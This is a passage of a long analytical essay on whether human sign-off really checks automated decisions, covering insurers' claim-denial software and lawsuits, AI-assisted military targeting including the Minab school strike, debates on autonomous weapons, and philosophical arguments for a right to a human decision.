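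time per case = working time ÷ number of cases.

One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,025 a day over roughly 40 working days. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day could have spent about 9.5 seconds on each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, a day's denials would have taken about an hour.

| Time per claim | Claims one doctor can review in a day | Doctors needed for 3,025 claims |
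|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | About an eighth of one |
| 1 minute | 480 | About 6 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | About 32 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | About 63 |

A vitamin D test may not need a ten-minute review. But even a one-minute review, barely enough time to open the file and see why the patient's doctor ordered the test, would have required six times the staff.

Cigna had a financial reason not to hire doctors to read these files. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs more than that, the insurer would do better to pay the claim without reviewing it. A rule that forced doctors to read the files would therefore probably have led Cigna to pay most of the claims unread, as it had before. Officers' limited time had similarly restricted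 how many debts Australia's welfare department could pursue, until Robodebt removed the officers from the process.

### How long a patient needs care

UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide government-funded health insurance, mostly to older Americans. They cover some care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay, but the insurer can stop paying while the patient is still there.

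Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads the lawsuit, which began in November 2023.

| | What the patients allege | What UnitedHealth says | What the court has done |
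|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | nH Predict decides in place of doctors | Only its doctors can deny care | Left the question for later |
| Staff's freedom to disagree | Staff must follow the prediction or risk dismissal | Denies it | Ordered the company to produce staff records |
| Appeals | A patient who wins soon gets another denial | Denies it | Assumed it was true when deciding whether the case could proceed |

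The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two remaining claims rest on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealthcare told patients that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The lawsuit therefore depends on whether people made the decisions, and a jury could find for the patients even if nH Predict's estimates were good. The judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage and did not find that they were.

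UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review each patient's clinical information. The description of nH Predict as a planning tool is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling, in which the judge recorded that the company denied using nH Predict at all. Perhaps the earlier denial concerned only coverage decisions.

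If the system works as UnitedHealth describes it, it is much better than PxDx, because only a doctor can deny coverage, while any coordinator can approve it. But the coordinators choose which cases the doctors see. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to an average over many patients, a coordinator could still allow one patient a long stay, but only by shortening other patients' stays.

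Evidence on this may emerge before the trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether its designers meant nH Predict to replace doctors, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

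UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) had given the patients until 31 December to seek approval for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Minute Entry* (2026) for a hearing on 1 September, asked both sides for a joint proposal on extensions.

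### Ninety per cent of what?

Social media posts about the lawsuit often cite a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the patients' complaint, where it means the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about two reversals, and the other 998 denials would go unexamined.

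The same newsletter gives 2023 figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers. ProPublica reported Cigna's rates from a congressional inquiry. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facility admission requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
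|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, according to the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 2 |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers | 12% | Over 80% | About 100 |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | About 20% | About 80% | About 160 |
| Admission to a nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 171 |

In the last row, patients or their doctors appealed 180 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers reversed 171. Nobody looked again at the other 820. If every reversal corrected a mistake and the insurers were right to uphold the remaining nine, the error rate for all denials lies between

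171 ÷ 1,000 = 17.1 per cent and (171 + 820) ÷ 1,000 = 99.1 per cent.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true figure lower than 95 per cent. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know how, and their cases may be just as strong. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer misjudged the file. In the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, pointed to missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials.

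UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, which counts against its first review. A company that reverses almost every denial on appeal either made its first decisions without the facts, ignored the facts, or gives way to anyone who complains, and any of these is bad for the patients who didn't appeal. The figure doesn't measure how well nH Predict works, because it covers denials of admission, while Lokken's dispute was about how long he could stay.

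### California's act and Medicare's trial

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on group data.

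The act covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so it would apply to PxDx despite Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm". Insurers can still let software approve claims, so doctors don't have to read the 94 per cent. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds can't have considered any patient's history, but the act sets no minimum time per case, and a regulator would have to ask for the records to find out how fast the doctor signed. The act probably wouldn't have helped someone like Lokken, because the federal law that defeated most of his estate's claims also overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans.

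Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial in six states called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Technology companies use software to check requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may recommend not paying. The companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a clinician who often disagrees with the software may cost her employer money.

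Medicare could have independent doctors re-read a random sample of WISeR denials to estimate the error rate, which can't be worked out from appeals. Medicare could also publish how many cases each clinician reviews in a day.

### Whom the signature protects

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require a human reviewer can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't make the corrections these policies expect. Worse, he argued, the promise of a human check reassures the public about a flawed system and lets the organisations behind it shift responsibility to the reviewer. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then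 to submit that case for public approval.

PxDx fits his argument well, although Cigna is a private company. A doctor's signature made an automated denial look like a medical judgement. A former executive who helped conceive the process told ProPublica that the team worried it fell into a legal grey zone, until the company's lawyers said it was fine.

But scrapping the requirement wouldn't have helped van Terheyden, because Cigna could then have denied the claim without even a doctor's click. The requirement also gave Maryland's insurance regulator grounds to question PxDx, and UnitedHealth's promise that physicians decide allowed the Lokken lawsuit to continue. Green's objection is strongest against rules that nobody enforces.

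In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human reviewers and operators can absorb blame and so protect the system, even when they had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

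Her account fits a care coordinator who has to stay close to a prediction she didn't make and then face the family, but it fits Cigna's medical directors less well. If ProPublica's reporting is right, they put a physician's name to judgements that nobody had made, and they share the blame for that. Cigna deserves more of the blame, because it sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. The patients in both lawsuits have sued the companies, not the doctors.

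### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to give a case a real review. Dividing her working hours by her caseload gives the average time she had for each case, so this can be checked without guessing what she was thinking. The same calculation works for officers who approve targets in war.

The reviewing doctor also needs the file, the treating doctor's reasons and an explanation of why the software flagged the case. The Dutch benefit officials never had such an explanation. The doctor should be able to ask for anything missing before she decides. Cigna offers to discuss a denial with the patient's doctor, but only after issuing it.

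A reviewer needs the authority to approve care without a superior's permission, as UnitedHealth gives its coordinators, and she mustn't be penalised for using it. A goal of staying within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction penalises a coordinator for disagreeing with it, even when she is right. Doctors who take time to read the files also look worse on a scorecard that counts only cleared cases. An employer could instead judge reviewers by how often independent doctors agree with them.

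These conditions make good judgement possible but don't guarantee it. The doctors who diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 had an hour and were free to disagree with it, yet they gained almost nothing from its advice. An insurer could test its reviewers by slipping claims that independent doctors have found valid into the queue of proposed denials and counting how many the reviewers approve, which would be none for a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds.

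## Choosing military targets with AI

Armed forces use software for much the same reason as insurers, to handle more cases than their staff otherwise could. They also say that a person makes every final decision. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim can pay it months later, but nobody can reverse an air strike.

### Recommending a target and attacking it

Targeting software used for decision support suggests people or places to attack, and an officer approves or rejects each suggestion. A program that lists twenty suspected tanks for an officer is decision support, however much the officer relies on it. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that patrols an area and strikes any tank its camera recognises.

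Governments have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the American definitions depend mainly on what the human operator does. The Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system too. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive.

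Israel's Lavender and America's Maven, two of the most disputed AI systems in recent wars, recommend targets to people. Yet for years, coverage of AI in war focused mostly on Terminator-style weapons, as Fortune (2024) noted.

### Twenty seconds per person

Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, reported for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that looked for members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said almost everyone in Gaza was given a risk score from 1 to 100, based on traits such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, they said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and their homes as possible targets for air strikes.

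The army let officers adopt the list without checking why the software had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source quoted in Longreads (2024) called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. By the same account, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour day and all 37,000 in 26 days. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman the software had wrongly marked, but not a male teacher who had acquired a militant's old phone. An officer would have had to open the raw intelligence to find that mistake.

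The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the software existed and that people had to approve the strikes, but they disagree, as Cigna and its critics do, about whether the approval involved any judgement. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that anyone had time to follow it, but a log of when officers opened and approved each file would largely settle the question.

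### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and that Iranian state media put the toll at at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

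The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was still next door. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed three public entrances, blue and pink walls and a painted sports field. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) notes that the school also had its own website.

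The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But no other country in the war uses Tomahawks, and people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times in March that it had found the United States responsible. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe they had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

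How the school got onto the target list is less certain, because the accounts come from unnamed officials. They say the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied old data that still classed the building as military. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, ranks targets and suggests weapons for them. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, when American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000.

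The information was therefore incomplete, like the electrician's file. The military had recorded the missing fact years earlier, but it never reached the software meant to combine such facts.

### What AI contributed to the strike

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no reporting shows an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Public statements about AI's role in the strike differ in what they claim and in how much the speakers could know.

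| Who | When | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, to The New York Times | March 2026 | New technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human |
| Anthropic's chief executive | June 2026 | He doesn't know how the military used the company's model, Claude |
| Unnamed sources, to CNN | July 2026 | Commanders disregarded warnings that target records were out of date |
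| Officials, to Bloomberg | September 2026 | Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information |
| Palantir | September 2026 | It isn't responsible for the underlying data, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

The officials' accounts from March and September conflict less than they seem to. Staff who trust software, without good reason, to catch old data are making a human mistake about what the software can do. This resembles automation bias, although the lack of a warning was part of what misled them.

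CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the others. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts about records that needed checking. They said analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, and hurried commanders approved strikes on fixed sites that remained largely unverified. Perhaps the alerts were in one program while the staff who relied on Maven were looking at another.

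It matters which account is right, because they call for different remedies. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This should help an officer who would otherwise get no warning, but it won't do much if a commander receives a warning and ignores it to save time.

Old data has led to similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Military Times reports that Maven recognises objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, but that weakness probably didn't matter at Minab, where the error was already in the database.

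As with Robodebt, the software made many more cases possible. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, though each review could take longer than that because many people worked at once and started before the war. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and Maven made it easier to meet that demand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

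There were also fewer people to check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

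Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards rather than on whether a person or a machine decides. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of the investigation into the Iran school strike, so the public could not check that decision. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the findings back until after the elections of 3 November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force the Pentagon to release them.

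### "A human makes the final decision"

Accounts differ on what Claude does inside Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets.

Two days before the war, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company wouldn't yet provide Claude for fully autonomous weapons, because AI wasn't reliable enough and proper guardrails didn't exist. He accepted partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence. His position allows Claude to help recommend targets, provided that an officer decides.

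In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he thought the military had followed this principle at Minab, although he didn't know exactly how it had used Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he can't know whether the principle was followed without knowing how Claude was used. But an officer could have approved the strike whatever Claude did, and Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that people always keep the final authority. Even so, the principle offers little reassurance, because an officer can approve a target without learning that it is a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, made a related point at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

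### People as sensor data

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often speak of digital dehumanisation. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, uses the term to mean reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions that harm them.

Designers of an autonomous weapon describe a target as a pattern in sensor data, known as a target profile. For a person, the profile might be an upright, human-sized source of heat with a long object in its hands. The weapon compares its sensor readings with the profile and attacks when the match is close enough. A farmer carrying a spade might match it, and so might a soldier who is trying to surrender, although the laws of war forbid attacking him. The designers could spare him only by describing surrender as a pattern too, which the sensors would then have to detect.

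If the officers' account is right, Lavender did something similar with phone records, although a person reviewed each match before the bombing. But when that person checked only that the target was male, he was also matching people to a profile, and a much cruder one than the software's. Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanisation can therefore occur in the human review as well as in the software.

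The campaign's complaint that people become nothing but data fits Minab less well. As far as anyone has shown, no software matched the children to a profile. The planners had a record of a building, and the children did not appear in it. More data about the people inside would have given them a better chance of survival.

### Dignity and death by missile

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, gave an influential version of the moral argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). Killing in war is lawful only if it isn't arbitrary. He argued that it is arbitrary unless it follows from a person's informed and careful consideration of whether to take a life. A machine can run through a procedure, but it can't weigh the value of a life, so nobody may delegate the decision to it.

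Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a similar argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death. He thought it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons choose whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. He later added that a person who faces a human enemy can at least hope to appeal to that enemy's humanity, but has no such hope with an algorithm, because no one would hear the appeal.

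In a 2016 essay, *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?*, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued that other weapons treat their victims no better than autonomous ones do, and that it hardly matters to the victims whether a person or a program controls the weapon. The Minab strike supports his argument. By all accounts people approved it, yet the children had no more chance to appeal to anyone's humanity than if a program had launched the missiles.

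Amanda Sharkey, who studies the ethics of robotics and opposes autonomous weapons, also warned against relying on dignity to argue against them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), she found that the word has several meanings and that only some of them count against these weapons in particular. She thought campaigners had other strong arguments, such as that the weapons may fail to tell civilians from soldiers and may make wars more likely.

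Fewer civilian deaths might also matter more than how someone made the decision. Suppose human-approved strikes kill 10 civilians in every 100 attacks and autonomous weapons would kill 6. Anyone who would still ban the weapons has to explain why keeping the decision human justifies four more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such a reduction is possible, partly because machines don't shoot out of fear or anger. Removing fear and anger wouldn't correct errors in the data, though, and an autonomous weapon that took its targets from the same database could have hit the same school.

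Asaro could reply to Birnbacher that an officer who launches a missile has at least considered whether to attack that place. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon may have considered that too. War on the Rocks argues that human judgement belongs at the point when someone authorises force, before the weapon is used, because even many conventional weapons can't be continuously supervised afterwards. The argument depends on how much the commander can know about whom the weapon will attack. A commander who sends it against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for an hour knows a good deal, while one who sends it into a town for a week to look for armed men has considered none of the people it will kill. By the same standard, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has hardly considered that person.

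### Two more years of talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others. Governments have not agreed to negotiate one. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes a five-day conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. There, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". The group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

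UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on firm rules immediately, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible.

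Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations. Countries used the Assembly to negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would likewise fail to bind some of the countries most likely to use them.

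Even a treaty that every government joined might not cover Lavender or Maven, because an officer approves the targets. The Red Cross says governments must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, and an army could claim to comply by having someone click "approve". To cover such systems, governments would need rules for the approval itself. Like insurers' doctors, officers need time and a complete file. For a fixed target like the one in Minab, the rules could require an officer to compare the database entry with a recent satellite image before approving the strike.

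## Whether it would be wrong to let a more accurate machine decide

Giving officers more time and fuller files makes sense only if a person ought to decide. Suppose the bank's software improves until it can phone the electrician, ask why her income stopped and take the broken wrist into account. Suppose too that the best loan officers misjudge 200 of every 1,000 applicants, while the software misjudges 100. Keeping the officers would then mean that another 100 people in every 1,000 either miss out on a loan they could have repaid or get one they can't. Anyone who would still keep the officers needs a reason that doesn't depend on catching mistakes.

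Rejecting a more accurate machine can cause harm. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes software in Flint, Michigan, that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. But only people can be wronged by a refusal to listen to them, so the moral arguments for human judgement have to concern decisions about people rather than pipes.

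### What the Pope objects to

In his May 2026 encyclical (a papal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV warned that institutions may hand decisions about jobs, credit, public services and people's reputations entirely to automated systems. Quoting an earlier text, he wrote that these systems lack "compassion, mercy, forgiveness" and, above all, any hope that people can change. He added that an algorithm may select who is worthy without anyone taking responsibility for the judgement. The exclusion then looks neutral and objective, which makes it hard to dispute.

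These claims don't all need religious belief.

| Claim | Does it depend on theology? |
|---|---|
| Automated systems lack mercy and the hope that people change | Partly, because it draws on a religious view of what a person is |
| Nobody answers for the judgement | No |
| Exclusion looks neutral, so people struggle to object | No, and researchers can test it |
| Every person has a dignity that no score can reduce | Yes for Leo XIV, who bases it on creation in God's image, but human rights law asserts it too |

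Leo XIV says that AI has no experiences and no moral conscience. Philosophers dispute whether software could ever have either, and he gives little argument for his view. But his case depends on this claim less than it might seem to. He accepts that software can simulate empathy, and he describes mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions". A government that cancels unpayable debts shows mercy in this sense even if the official who signs the order feels nothing.

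To remedy the missing responsibility, he wants people to be able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it, monitor it and repair any harm. A bank could meet all these demands without an officer deciding each case.

### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

The claim about responsibility has a secular version:

1. Anyone whose decision seriously harms a person owes her reasons that she can examine and dispute.
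2. Those reasons must come from someone who will defend them, and who will change the decision if they turn out to be bad.
3. Software can write reasons, but nobody can hold it responsible for them.
4. So a person must make the decision.

The last step doesn't follow from the premises, which show only that someone must answer for the decision. That person need not have made it. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that people put reasons into an algorithm when they design it, by choosing what it predicts, which data it learns from and how to test it. If the electrician asks why the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent, the head of lending can reply that loans above that cutoff lose money, and if she shows that they don't, he can change it.

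Huq also observes that governments often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, declines to hear appeals without explaining why. This is weaker evidence, since a common practice can still be wrong. A court that declines an appeal also usually leaves in place a judgement that another court has explained.

Having a person sign a decision doesn't ensure that anyone can answer for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to let AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and documents, then recommend approving, denying or changing the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling if she agreed. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

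Judges have long signed drafts that their clerks wrote, so a referee can reasonably sign a ruling she didn't write, but she should be able to defend it. If a claimant asked the referee why she had believed the employer, the referee might have to admit that she had never considered the question. Disagreeing with the draft would also take more effort than agreeing, because she would have to revise the ruling and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The state could test the arrangement by asking referees to explain, without the draft in front of them, why the losing side lost.

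### Who would appeal

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the mistake was discovered only when an official looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Huq thinks the story, which seems to support a right to human review, is misleading because it shows a review that corrects an error but leaves out reviews that introduce errors.

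He doubts that most people who appeal would have good cases. Wealth, education and confidence also affect who complains, and some people lie. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 40 appeal, and a reviewer lets in 30. Another 200 applicants who were correctly refused also appeal, and the reviewer lets in 40. Although she accepts three-quarters of the good appeals and only a fifth of the bad ones, the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 110 (100 − 30 + 40).

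Whether that matters depends on how many homes the agency has. If it can house everyone who qualifies, many people would accept giving 40 places to families who don't qualify in order to house 30 families in need. If it has a fixed number of homes, those 40 places come from other families who qualify, and they don't complain because they never find out that they lost a place.

Huq would rather correct the system than its individual results. Better data would protect everyone the background check might confuse with somebody else, including people who would never appeal. He therefore tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* draws the general lesson that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes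 them.

This proposal would have stopped Robodebt, which was very badly calibrated. It would do less for an individual, because a well-calibrated tool can still be mistaken about Taylor, and Huq accepts that such a mistake would not by itself wrong her. He compares such a tool with the criminal courts, which convict some innocent people because they require proof only beyond reasonable doubt. But those courts also give each defendant a hearing and a chance to appeal, so the comparison supports both an accurate system and a way for individuals to challenge it.

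Huq also argues that hearing people out is often pointless, because many laws make the outcome depend on a short, fixed list of facts. The kitchen hand's case shows the limit of this argument. Australian law made her benefit depend strictly on her earnings in each fortnight, so she needed someone to listen when the department got those earnings wrong.

Huq is less sure of his reply to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it treats her as an equal with moral responsibility of her own, which includes giving her a part in decisions about her. Huq says he doesn't find this compelling as a general matter but admits that he may not have a complete answer. If Allan is right, no improvement in accuracy could make up for leaving her out of the decision.

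### Choosing a worse judge

Many governments have already endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, names Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and the African Union among them. The paper describes different forms of the right. People might be able to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, or opt out and have a person decide from the start. A law might also bar machines from making certain decisions.

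Huq mainly objects to review after a decision is made. Opting out is justified separately, because people may take risks with their own interests. A patient can choose a doctor she trusts over software that makes fewer mistakes, and if the doctor misses something, the patient suffers most of the harm. The electrician might reasonably accept a higher chance of a wrongful refusal in return for talking to someone.

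A right to opt out works badly when others bear the consequences. The roofer can't be allowed to choose a judge who is worse at spotting dangerous defendants, because any future victims of his would be harmed by that choice. People with something to hide would also choose whichever judge is easier to fool. The right therefore suits medicine much better than bail, and it suits lending only if the bank can cover the extra losses. The paper adds that, in practice, it isn't always clear whether a human or an AI made a decision. It would be unclear, for example, if an officer asked an AI assistant about the electrician's file before phoning her.

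### Predicting from other people's behaviour

The software judges the electrician partly by what other borrowers with similar records did. Carsten Orwat, a German researcher, argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (2024) that sorting people by statistical group in this way fails to treat them as individuals. He also worries that detailed profiles limit people's freedom to develop their own personalities. One way to put the argument is that a person can always turn out differently from others who resemble her. An institution that decides from the resemblance alone ignores that possibility, so it doesn't treat her as someone who shapes her own life.

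Under German constitutional law, a statute can be struck down for violating human dignity. Huq cites a 2006 judgment against a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state would have treated the people on board as objects. Elsewhere the word is used loosely. One survey found American Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses, and Schopenhauer called it "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Orwat's argument is stronger than most appeals to dignity because it identifies what the institution does wrong.

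But people generalise too. A loan officer who distrusts self-employed applicants is also judging the electrician by others, based on fewer cases than the software uses and a less reliable memory of them. The bail judges who gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses were generalising as well. Software can also use facts about the individual, such as the electrician's answer to the imagined bank's question about her wrist. Every forecast has to generalise to some extent, because the only way to learn how a broken wrist affects repayments is to look at other people who have had one.

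The argument has more force when the decision concerns what someone has already done. Huq explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walking past believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner needn't look for an explanation, but the friend should wonder what is wrong with her eyes, because only her belief depended on what the screen was actually showing.

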